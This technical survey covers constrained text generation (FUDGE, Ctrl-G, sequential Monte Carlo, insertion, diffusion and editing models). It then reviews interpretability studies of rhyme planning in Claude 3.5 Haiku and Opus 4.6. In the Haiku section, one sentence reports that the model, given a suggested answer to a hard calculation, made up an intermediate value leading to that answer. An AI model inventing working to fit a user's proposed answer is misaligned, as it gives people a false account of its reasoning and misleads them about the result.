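In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a separate small network to estimate the probability that an unfinished text will meet the constraint once complete. They took finished texts labelled by whether they meet the constraint, cut each one off at many points, and trained the network to predict the label from the beginning alone. During writing, the program multiplies the language model's probability for each of the 200 most likely tokens by the network's estimate.

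In one test, the program received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to add a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. Three classifiers, trained on ten million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, handled one requirement each. The rhyme classifier also received the target sound and the number of syllables left.

Plain GPT-2 Medium never succeeded. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's lines scored only 45%, mostly because the automatic checker was narrow. One FUDGE line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables it could have used "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

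FUDGE influences early words without running any continuations. This is amortization, since its classifier learned from millions of finished texts which beginnings tend to end well. It also makes the method less reliable, because a wrong estimate can lead the text away from any rhyme. FUDGE's lines were also less fluent than plain GPT-2's.

Yang and Klein also tried an older method whose classifiers take GPT-2's last hidden layer as input instead of the text. These classifiers predicted rhyme and metre very poorly, and the method never produced a correct couplet. Yang and Klein suspect the information is hard to extract from that layer. The result is weak evidence about other layers or larger models.

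### Computing the success probability in a simpler model

Summing over all possible futures is intractable for a transformer, but some simpler models allow an exact calculation. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model for this in a system called GeLaTo. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the next state and for the token it outputs, so given the current state, the future does not depend on the earlier text. GeLaTo trains the hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model, without reference to any constraint.

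GeLaTo handles only required keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G, handles any constraint that can be written as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and tracks progress toward meeting the constraint. For the phrase "gets cold", the automaton needs three states: nothing matched yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. For a rhyme, the automaton could accept any text whose last word is on a list of rhyming words.

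Let wₜ(z, a) be the chance of ending in an accepting state when, after t tokens, the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton is in state a. At the end of the text, w is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow from later ones:

wₜ(z, a) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × wₜ₊₁(z′, a′), summed over next states z′ and tokens x,

where a′ is the automaton's state after it reads x. This works backwards from the end, like the calculation at the junctions of the maze. The program fills in the whole table before it writes anything. Then, for each candidate token, it averages w over the hidden states that fit the text so far and multiplies the result by the language model's probability.

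A token that makes the constraint impossible to meet gets a success probability of exactly zero, so the finished text always meets the constraint. When GPT-2 models were used to write sentences from given concepts, Ctrl-G included all the concepts in every sentence and reached a BLEU score of 31.5, while FUDGE included them all in 47% of sentences and scored 24.6.

The researchers also paired Ctrl-G with TULU2, a seven-billion-parameter model, and compared the combination with GPT-4 on inserting text into stories. When the insertions had to contain given phrases and have a given length, 82% of Ctrl-G's met both constraints and read well, against 14% of GPT-4's. Part of this gap exists because GPT-4 received the constraints only as instructions. GPT-4 still wrote better text when it only had to continue a story.

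The calculation is exact only for the hidden Markov model. The one used with TULU2 has 32,768 hidden states, enough to track common word patterns, but it captures much less meaning than a transformer does. It could learn that "rabbit" often follows "starving", but probably not that a line about hunger suits a man who grabs a carrot, so the language model has to supply that connection.

Multiplying the language model's probabilities by a separate estimate can also, in effect, count the constraint twice. This happens when the model has already learned to use the given words, because its own probabilities then favour openings that lead to them. In that case, GeLaTo instead uses a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions. The same problem should arise with any model that has learned to plan rhymes.

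Recent work extends the approach to other kinds of constraint. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses hidden Markov models to steer text towards qualities such as style and safety, which have no simple logical definition. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G's calculation to control the structure of a model's written reasoning. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) handles nondeterministic automata, which can express some constraints with far fewer states, and estimates the success probability by sampling.

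### Keeping and dropping weighted samples

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion from masking by writing several partial texts, called particles, in parallel and resampling them. At each step, the program extends every particle by one token, updates its weight, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

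When the program extends the particles with masking, it multiplies each particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask allowed. With ten particles in the example, about seven begin with A and three with B. At the next step the mask allows 0.1 of the probability after A and 0.6 after B, so the total weights are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Redrawing ten particles gives on average 2.8 that begin with A and 7.2 that begin with B, which are the correct proportions.

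Sequential Monte Carlo aims to sample from the constrained distribution, and using more particles brings it closer to that distribution. Beam search instead looks for the single most probable text, and a wider beam makes odd results more likely. Lew and colleagues found that, with a wide beam, the best completion of "The Fed says" was just "no". That completion had a probability of only about one in 125,000, but any particular longer completion was even less probable, because the longer ones share their probability among a vast number of variants.

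In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a partly written program. With ten particles, accuracy rose from 21% to 41% on data-science code, from 53% to 62% on database queries, and from 6% to 42% on stating an agent's goal in a formal language. In three of the four areas they tested, small models using this method beat models more than eight times larger.

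Loula and colleagues found that correcting the masking brought modest gains and that the extra checks contributed more to this improvement. They suggest that masking may distort code less than ordinary prose. The checks assess the output so far, not what could follow it.

That is a serious limitation for rhymes. Until the last word, a rhyme mask allows nearly everything, so the particles keep similar weights and the program has no basis for favoring "His hunger" over "He washed". By the time the weights differ, all ten lines may lead to words that don't rhyme. The ideal remedy is to weight each particle by its probability of success from the start, which again requires estimating the future. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) belongs to a line of work that guides the particles through intermediate targets, which gradually approach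 the constrained distribution. Loula and colleagues avoid learned estimates because such estimates require extensive training for each problem.

The plain method is practical when a program can detect problems early. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it to make small language models follow grammar constraints when writing text for language learners.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a procedure that, unlike these, goes back to rewrite a finished text. It starts from a text written under masking, cuts it at a random point and writes a new ending, also under masking. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the model is to write each version. The sum over all legal texts, which nobody can compute, cancels out of this comparison. Repeating the process brings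 the results closer to the correct distribution. This is revision in the sense of the maze, but the program picks the cut at random instead of looking for the word that caused the problem.

### The cost in forward passes

Most of these methods need extra runs of a model to estimate the future. In the table, k is the beam width, C the number of required tokens, ℓ the horizon and N the number of particles.

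| Method | Language-model passes per token | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | none |
| Masking | 1 | legality check on possible next tokens |
| Beam search | k | none |
| Grid beam search | up to k × (C + 1) | none |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque, greedy | k, plus about ℓ for each candidate it looks ahead from | none |
| FUDGE | 1 | up to 200 classifier runs |
| Ctrl-G | 1 | a table computed in advance, plus an update at each token |
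| Sequential Monte Carlo | N | checks on partial texts |

The beam and sampling versions of NeuroLogic A\*esque multiply the lookahead computation by the number of continuations, so Lu and colleagues tried only the greedy version when GPT-2 had to write sentences from given concepts without fine-tuning. Ctrl-G's extra computation grows with the size of the automaton and with the square of the number of hidden states, but it doesn't depend on the size of the language model. Lew and colleagues reduce the computation needed for particles by storing the model's internal states for beginnings that several particles share.

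Despite its name, Fu and co-authors' "Lookahead Decoding" speeds up text generation by working on several future tokens in parallel, and does not enforce constraints.

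## Algorithms that write the constrained word first

A program that writes "His" before choosing a rhyme must estimate how likely the line is to end in one. A program can instead choose the rhyme first and write the rest of the line to fit it.

The probability of a line is the same in whichever order its words are multiplied out, so a model can start from the end. With every factor also conditioned on the first line of the couplet,

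P(line) = P(last word) × P(word before it | last word) × …

If a single token decides the rhyme, each candidate for this first token has a success probability of 1 or 0, because nothing the program writes afterwards can affect the rhyme. Masking is therefore exact here, although it distorts text written forwards.

Writing the last word first doesn't remove the problem, because the probability of a last word is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines that end in it. A model that ranks "rabbit" against "habit" correctly must therefore reflect how many good lines lead up to each. A model trained on reversed lines can learn this from how often each word ends a line, which is amortization again. A program that chooses its rhyme word more crudely may choose one that no good line leads up to.

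### Writing outwards from a required word

*Backward and Forward Language Modeling for Constrained Sentence Generation* (Mou, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind. It uses recurrent networks, the main type of neural language model before transformers, and starts from the required word. One network writes the words before it, from right to left, back to the beginning of the sentence. A second network takes that half as input and writes the words that follow. If the required word is a rhyme at the end of a line, the first network writes all the other words.

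The system was trained on 25,000 titles of computer science papers and evaluated by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Excluding the starting word, its perplexity was 153.7, compared with 134.8 for an ordinary left-to-right model. Titles often follow templates, and a model that starts from a randomly chosen word has no information about where that word falls in the template. By about the fourth word from the start, the difference had almost disappeared. An ordinary model that received the required word as an extra input at every step had the lowest perplexity, 121.8, but nothing forced it to use the word.

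Two other versions did worse. In one, a single network added a word on each side at every step (162.9). In the other, two networks wrote their halves independently (169.9). *BFGAN* (2018) points out a weakness in even the best version, which is that the two networks never train together. During training the forward network continues from halves that people wrote, but in use it continues from the backward network's output. BFGAN therefore trains the two jointly, with a third network to guide them.

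### Choosing the rhymes before the poem

Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Topical Poetry*, built Hafez, a program that writes sonnets on any topic a user supplies.

1. It lists 1,000 words and phrases related to the topic.
2. It groups them by sound and draws seven rhyming pairs at random, favouring pairs close to the topic.
3. It builds an automaton that accepts every sequence of words with the right metre and the chosen words at the ends of the lines.
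4. It runs a beam search through the automaton, using a recurrent network trained on song lyrics to score the candidates.

The third step leaves plenty to search. One automaton contained 10²²⁹ paths, most of them meaningless.

Choosing the rhyme words in advance helps little if the search still runs forwards, because the automaton allows only the chosen word at the end of a line, and probably none of the 50 partial texts in the beam leads naturally into it. Hafez therefore writes the whole sonnet in reverse, starting from the last word of the last line, so it can choose almost any word in its vocabulary to go before a rhyme. The difficulty moves to the beginning of each line, where one of the 50 candidates has to make sense after the punctuation of the line above.

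A later version used a network that receives all fourteen rhyme words before it writes anything. Human judges preferred its sonnets in 57% of comparisons and the original network's in 21%, although both versions used the same rhyme words in the same places. The sonnets seem to improve when the network can use all the rhyme words in writing every line.

Hafez never changes a rhyme word after selecting it. For the topic "love at first sight", it paired "happy" with the near-rhyme "Cincinnati", so it had to end the stanza with "And wander down the streets of Cincinnati."

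DeepRapper, a system for Chinese rap lyrics, reverses the words within each line but writes the lines in their normal order. Xue, Song and colleagues (2021), in *DeepRapper*, also give a small bonus to words that rhyme with the word in the same position, counting from the end, of the previous line:

new score of w = 0.95 × P(w) + 0.05 × (1 if w has the matching vowel, otherwise 0).

With reversed lines, 67% of the rhymes were correct. The same system trained to write from left to right got 45% correct, but its perplexity was better (3.70 versus 5.65) because reversed text is harder to predict. Reversal probably helps partly because the rhyme always comes first in a reversed line, while a left-to-right model must also work out when the line is about to end.

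### Inserting words into gaps

A program can also build a text by inserting words anywhere in it. *Insertion Transformer* (Stern, Chan and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that chooses a word c and a slot l together at each step, from a distribution P(c, l | text so far). A text of n words has n + 1 slots, counting the two ends. The model can make one insertion at a time or fill every slot at once. In the second mode, it could write "three friends ate lunch together" by starting with "ate", then adding "friends" and "together", then "three" and "lunch".

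Stern and colleagues delete random words from a sentence and train the model to predict the words missing from each gap. How they weight the missing words determines the order in which the model later writes. Equal weights teach it to accept any order. Weights proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is a word's distance from the middle of its gap, teach it to write the middle word first, which splits the gap in half. τ controls how strict this preference is.

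Halving the gaps is fast because a text of n words can be finished in as few as ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 rounds, which is three for a seven-word line. The model rarely needed more than one or two extra. After training on translations that an ordinary transformer had produced, it scored 27.4 BLEU on English–German translation, about the same as an ordinary transformer's 27.3. The same model trained to insert from left to right scored 23.9.

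Insertion can take more computation than left-to-right writing even when it takes fewer rounds, because each insertion changes the context of every other word and the model has to recompute all its internal states. *Reviser* (2026) estimates that writing a 128-token text by insertion takes about twice as much computation as writing it left to right if the text doubles in each round, and 65 times as much if the model inserts one token at a time.

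There is a theoretical case for writing words out of order. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proved that some distributions over strings of zeros and ones are easy to sample by insertion, but that no efficient left-to-right procedure can approximate them. The proof doesn't address whether ordinary language contains anything of this kind.

The Insertion Transformer starts with an empty text. *POINTER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is designed to include required words, and it starts with those words in the order the user gives. To create its training data, a program scores the importance of each word in a sentence, with nouns and verbs above articles and prepositions, and removes the least important words in stages, never two neighbours at once. The model learns to reverse these stages, so it writes important words first. For each gap it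 predicts either a word or a special "no insertion" token, and it stops when every gap gets that token.

POINTER only adds words, so it can't lose a required one. It finished 98% of its texts within four stages and wrote 1,000 restaurant and business reviews in 94 seconds. A method that builds a sentence as a tree, one word at a time, took 487 seconds, and a method that makes random edits took 33 hours. Judges found POINTER's news sentences more meaningful than the tree method's in 55% of comparisons and less meaningful in 23%, but they preferred human sentences to POINTER's by 57% to 22%.

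The model's typical fault is repetition, as in "delicious and delicious". This happens because it fills all the gaps in a stage at the same time, choosing each word independently of the others. A beam search within each stage reduces the problem but makes generation about 20 times slower.

### The carrot couplet, starting from "rabbit"

Here is the second line of the carrot couplet, worked by hand with POINTER's rules. The program is assumed to have access to the first line, and it adds nothing after "rabbit" so that the rhyme stays at the end. New words are in bold.

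| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | rabbit |
| 1 | **hunger** rabbit |
| 2 | **His** hunger **starving** rabbit |
| 3 | His hunger **like** starving rabbit |
| 4 | His hunger **was** like **a** starving rabbit |
| 5 | no insertions, so the line is finished |

At stage 1, the program must choose a word that connects a man grabbing a carrot with a rabbit, and "hunger" does. NeuroLogic A\*esque had to generate trial continuations to identify "His" as a promising start. Here the ending is already written by stage 2, and "His" is an easy choice because "hunger" needs a determiner.

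Inserting the middle word first would take only three stages, but that word might be "like", which does very little to narrow down the others. Inserting the most important words first is safer, though early mistakes then do more damage. If stage 1 had inserted "burrow", the line would have to be about a rabbit's home, because an insertion model cannot remove words.

### Filling masked positions in any order

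Text diffusion models start from a row of mask tokens. The network predicts a word for every masked position, and the program keeps a few of the predictions and repeats the cycle until no masks are left. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes training as the reverse process, in which a random share of the words in a real text is hidden and the network learns to restore them. To get a line ending in "rabbit", a user writes "rabbit" in the last position and lets the model fill in the rest.

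The user also has to choose how many masks to put in front of it. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) avoids this choice by going back to inserting one token at a time, at any position. These models were more flexible than masked diffusion when filling gaps of unknown length, and they wrote free text about as well as left-to-right models.

Being able to write in any order makes training harder. A left-to-right model learns one prediction problem for each position, while a diffusion model has to learn one for every possible pattern of masks. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) showed that even for simple kinds of data, many of these problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics. But a model can avoid the hard ones when it writes if it fills positions in a suitable order. In a Sudoku, some empty cells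 follow directly from the digits already there, while others depend on long chains of reasoning. Kim and colleagues' model solved under 7% of puzzles when it filled cells in random order, but almost 90% when they used its own probabilities to choose which cell to fill next. With this method, it beat left-to-right models with seven times as many parameters, even ones trained to follow a good order.

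The advantage also appears in large models, at least on Sudoku. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters scored 78 without special training on the puzzle, and a fine-tuned one with seven billion scored 80.

Choosing the order freely helps less on other tasks. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared three orders in the diffusion model LLaDA on four benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model answered 40.7% of problems correctly when it started with the positions it was most confident about, compared with 34.9% from left to right and 15.0% in random order. But with 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 78.7% from left to right and 67.1% in confidence order. The other three benchmarks showed the same reversal.

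A diffusion model may not write a rhyme word such as "rabbit" first unless someone places it at the end of the line. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) argues that predictions are usually most certain right next to existing text, so a model that fills its most confident positions first writes nearly from left to right.

### Constraints that link several positions

Writing a required word into a known position is simple. If the position is open, a diffusion model can be instructed to include the word, but this does not guarantee that the word will appear. In the keyword test from *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), models included an average of 3.6 to 3.7 of four required words, whichever sampling method they used.

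Format rules are harder, because the model predicts all the masked positions independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is reasonable in either position, but a model that draws the two characters separately may write "..". Ruling out illegal tokens one position at a time can't prevent this.

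Their solution is to draw each complete draft from

Given the current text and a constraint C, the probability of a draft that meets C is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its elements x₁ to x_L, each conditioned only on the current text. Drafts that don't meet C have probability zero.

The program expresses the constraint as an automaton and computes the same kind of table as Ctrl-G, but takes the probabilities from the diffusion model itself instead of a simpler stand-in. It then draws a draft that satisfies the constraint, keeps some of the tokens, masks the rest again and repeats. It can also draw the automaton's state at the midpoint first, then work on both halves in parallel, which reduces the number of consecutive steps from L to about log L.

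On a test of writing function calls, the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Running time increased by less than 5%. Every draft meets the constraint, but the drafts are exact samples only for a single round, in which the model treats the positions as independent. Sampling exactly from the model's constrained distribution over many rounds remains intractable.

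### Repairing a bad early choice

Standard masked diffusion keeps every token it fills in, just as POINTER keeps every word it inserts. Several systems can replace earlier words. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses a version of POINTER that can mask its own words and predict them again, because forced insertions had lowered the quality of the text.

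*Levenshtein Transformer* (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019) describes a model that edits text in rounds. In each round, the model selects which tokens to delete, then how many placeholders to add in each gap, and finally which word replaces each placeholder. It learns from an "expert" program that is given the target text and computes the shortest series of edits that produces it. The deletion part trains on the insertion part's output, so it learns to remove the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Ruis (2020), in *Insertion-Deletion Transformer*, trained deletion in a similar way and found that it substantially improved on insertion alone in artificial translation tasks.

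On English–German translation, the Levenshtein Transformer matched an ordinary transformer with beam search (27.3 against 27.2 BLEU) in a quarter of the time, using about two rounds of editing per sentence. Adding a search improved the results little. Gu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model can already delete a poor word and insert a better one, so an early mistake does less damage.

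A model that can delete words can delete a required word. In *Lexically Constrained Neural Machine Translation with Levenshtein Transformer*, Susanto, Chollampatt and Tan (2020) put required German terms into the first draft and measured how many remained in the final translation. The BLEU scores are for sentences with at least one required term.

| Version | Required terms in the output | BLEU |
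| --- | --- | --- |
| No terms supplied | 80.2% | 29.9 |
| Terms in the first draft | 94.4% | 29.9 |
| Deleting them forbidden | 99.6% | 30.4 |
| Splitting them also forbidden | 100% | 30.5 |

In one sentence the user required "berechnen" for "charge", and the model deleted it and wrote "verlangen". Protecting required terms from deletion improved the translations here, but these terms came from dictionary entries that matched the reference translation, so they were nearly always good choices. Protection would preserve a bad term just as well. It also makes required terms harder to reorder, which is a minor problem between English and German, where at least 97% of them keep their order.

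Deciding what to revise is difficult. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) lets a small diffusion model change any cell of a hard Sudoku at any time, and stops when the answer has stayed the same for five consecutive steps. Extra rounds of revision brought almost no improvement when the cells with the lowest model confidence were erased. Erasing cells at random worked better. One likely reason is that the model can assign high confidence to a wrong digit once it has fitted other digits around it.

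The same could happen to a line of verse built around the wrong rhyme. If "rabbit" is protected, the program can revise only the words before it. To test whether "habit" would have been better, it has to write a second line ending in "habit" and compare the two, which still means searching over endings.

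## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Hafez chooses its rhyme words first because its programmers wrote that step into it. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although nobody had programmed it to plan rhymes. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's internal state already represents "rabbit" and "habit", and changing those representations changes the second line.

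### Cross-layer transcoders

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for the model's MLP layers from units that are easier to interpret, called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a sound or a type of phrase. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active.

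The stand-in is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the internal state at one layer and contributes to the MLP updates at that layer and every later one. If h_ℓ is the state that the features at layer ℓ read, their activities are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's approximation of the MLP update at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all the features so far:

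m̂_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D so that m̂ is close to the real update, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

The copy is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model in this way, using their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, after they had left out the easiest ones.

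### Attribution graphs and why they need testing

To study one prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that they can't interpret. They also fix the attention weights at the values the real model used. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the real model's output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

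contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t.

An attribution graph maps these contributions from the prompt, through the features, to a single output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program removes about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers group similar features by hand.

The stand-in can match the model's output and still compute it differently. For example, a feature can write to every later layer, so a transcoder may represent a chain of several steps as separate direct links. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, and the researchers test it by intervening on that model. They suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, or inject a feature from another prompt.

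Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of interventions, which limits how far they could fit the labels to the results. But their procedure holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph. They regard changes in the text the model writes as the best evidence.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

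The researchers first traced the graph backwards from the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These activate "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break, which then contribute to "say rabbit" features at "starving", the word before the rhyme. The "say rabbit" features raise the probability of "rabbit". Other features respond to the "ab" sound in "grab" and promote words that share it.

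Both candidates are active at once. We would expect this from a search over endings, but also from a learned association between a sound and its common rhymes.

The researchers then intervened at the line break in two kinds of test. In one, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and looked at what the model would write next. In the other, they had the model regenerate the whole second line 500 times for each intervention and counted the last words. The table gives the most common results.

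| Change at the line break | After "like a starving" | Last word of a new line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, others about 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
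| Suppress the rhyme features | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress them and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The second row is the best evidence that the model stores a particular word at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" makes the model choose the other candidate, "habit", which still rhymes. If the model stored only the sound of "grab it", there would be no separate "rabbit" representation to suppress. "Like a starving habit" barely makes sense, so the representation at the line break can outweigh the meaning of the words just before the rhyme. When the rhyme features are suppressed instead, the model chooses a jaguar or a cobra, which fits the meaning but doesn't rhyme.

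The results for whole lines are less clear. The model ends the line with "rabbit" when it always takes its most probable token, but only 22% of the time when it samples at random. Suppressing "rabbit" during sampling makes "habit" somewhat less common and increases the share of lines ending in "it", such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it". Lines ending in "it" remain common even when both "rabbit" and "habit" are suppressed, so the model can also finish the couplet without relying on either word.

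The interventions were also very strong. Most set the suppressed features to −10 times their highest normal activity, although transcoder features are normally never negative. These interventions show that the state at the line break can control the ending, but they don't measure how much it contributes in ordinary use.

### Moving the intervention along the text

In the position test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green", one token position at a time. The probability of "green" as the last word rose only when they intervened at the line break.

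Injecting the feature had no effect at "starving", immediately before the rhyme. This helps to rule out the explanation that the feature merely made "green" more likely as the next word, since it should then have worked best there. Later positions must therefore use what the model stores at the line break. The planned-word features also seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads the word, and the "green" feature came from a different poem.

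### From "rabbit" to "like a"

To test whether the planned word also shapes the words before it, the researchers traced a second graph, from the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for comparison phrases that end in a noun, and these make "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

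This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's requirements for planning, because the same representation affects the final word and the phrase that prepares for it. The samples with "green" injected show this over a whole line. One ended with "freeing it from the garden's green", which keeps the carrot theme and adapts the wording to fit the new word.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

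If the 70% refers to 50 lines, one for each word in each poem, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either successes were counted leniently or the feature represents something broader than the word. The model also wrote lines leading to "green" and "rabbit" even though neither rhymes with "light", so at least under these strong interventions, it didn't reject an ending for breaking the rhyme.

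Haiku also worked backwards in a mathematics problem. When given a calculation it couldn't easily do and a suggested answer, it made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. The user supplied the target, so the example shows backward planning but not the model choosing an ending.

### What the experiment leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for some planned words, or the model sometimes doesn't plan. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which imply very different rates of planning.

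Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how often the model uses them. Anthropic says it takes a person a few hours to understand how the model processes even a prompt of a few dozen words.

Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph can show that information about "rabbit" moved from the line break to a later position, but not why the model attended to the line break. The graphs also don't normally show why a feature is inactive. If the network had briefly represented "bandit" as a candidate and then eliminated it, the "rabbit" graph would probably not show this. The method is therefore better at finding the candidates that remain than at finding a process that eliminates the others.

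Jacopin criticises the position test in particular, because it rests on a single poem and Lindsey and colleagues give neither the steering strength nor a baseline probability for "green". The size of the effect can also depend on which feature is injected. In one of Jacopin's experiments on a small open model, one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold and another raised it 33,860-fold.

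The missing intervention strength is a problem for the position test and the 25 poems, but not for the interventions in the table, where the researchers report it. The missing baseline matters less for the 25 poems, since unrelated poems would rarely end a line in "green" or "rabbit" by chance. A larger problem is that outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same system, because Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. Attempts to reproduce it on open models have had mixed results.

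### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), using a different method and a newer, larger production model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained two copies of the model together, one to describe an internal state in words and the other to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between states.

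At the line break, the description of Opus 4.6's state repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. Such inventions are common with this method, and the researchers advise readers to trust recurring themes over specific details.

To test the description, they edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a state from each version, took the difference Δ, and added it to the real state h at the line break:

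new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h, and α sets the strength of the change relative to that length. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

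Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, states that Opus 4.6 plans in advance to end its rhyme with "rabbit", but the evidence is weaker than for Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their edit may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general, because the word appeared in the edited description. They also replaced the state at the line break with the reconstructed "mouse" state, which consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku, at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning, but had no effect in Opus 4.6. They suggest that the larger model's plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

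The choice of couplet raises another doubt, because Opus 4.6 may have learned the second line from its training text. Its ordinary second line matched Haiku's word for word, and that line had been public since March 2025, when Perrigo's *Time* article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, quoted it. A model that has memorized a line could represent the last word early without having worked out a rhyme, so a couplet written after the model's training would be a better test.

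Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another early representation in Opus 4.6 that is harder to attribute to memory. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491. An attribution graph showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active as the model read the problem. When the model wrote the answer, it attended more strongly to this early result than to the tool's. Opus 4.6 had therefore computed part of its output well before writing it, though the experiment didn't test whether the early answer influenced the words in between.

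## Tests of rhyme planning in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have used open models, whose internal states anyone can change, to look for the kind of planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only one relies on the line break to choose its rhyme. Jacopin finds no rhyme plan at the line break in any model of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which token the researchers changed and which later words they checked.

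### One word ahead

The easiest planning task, choosing "a" or "an" to match the noun that follows, requires looking only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose "an" correctly, and only the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

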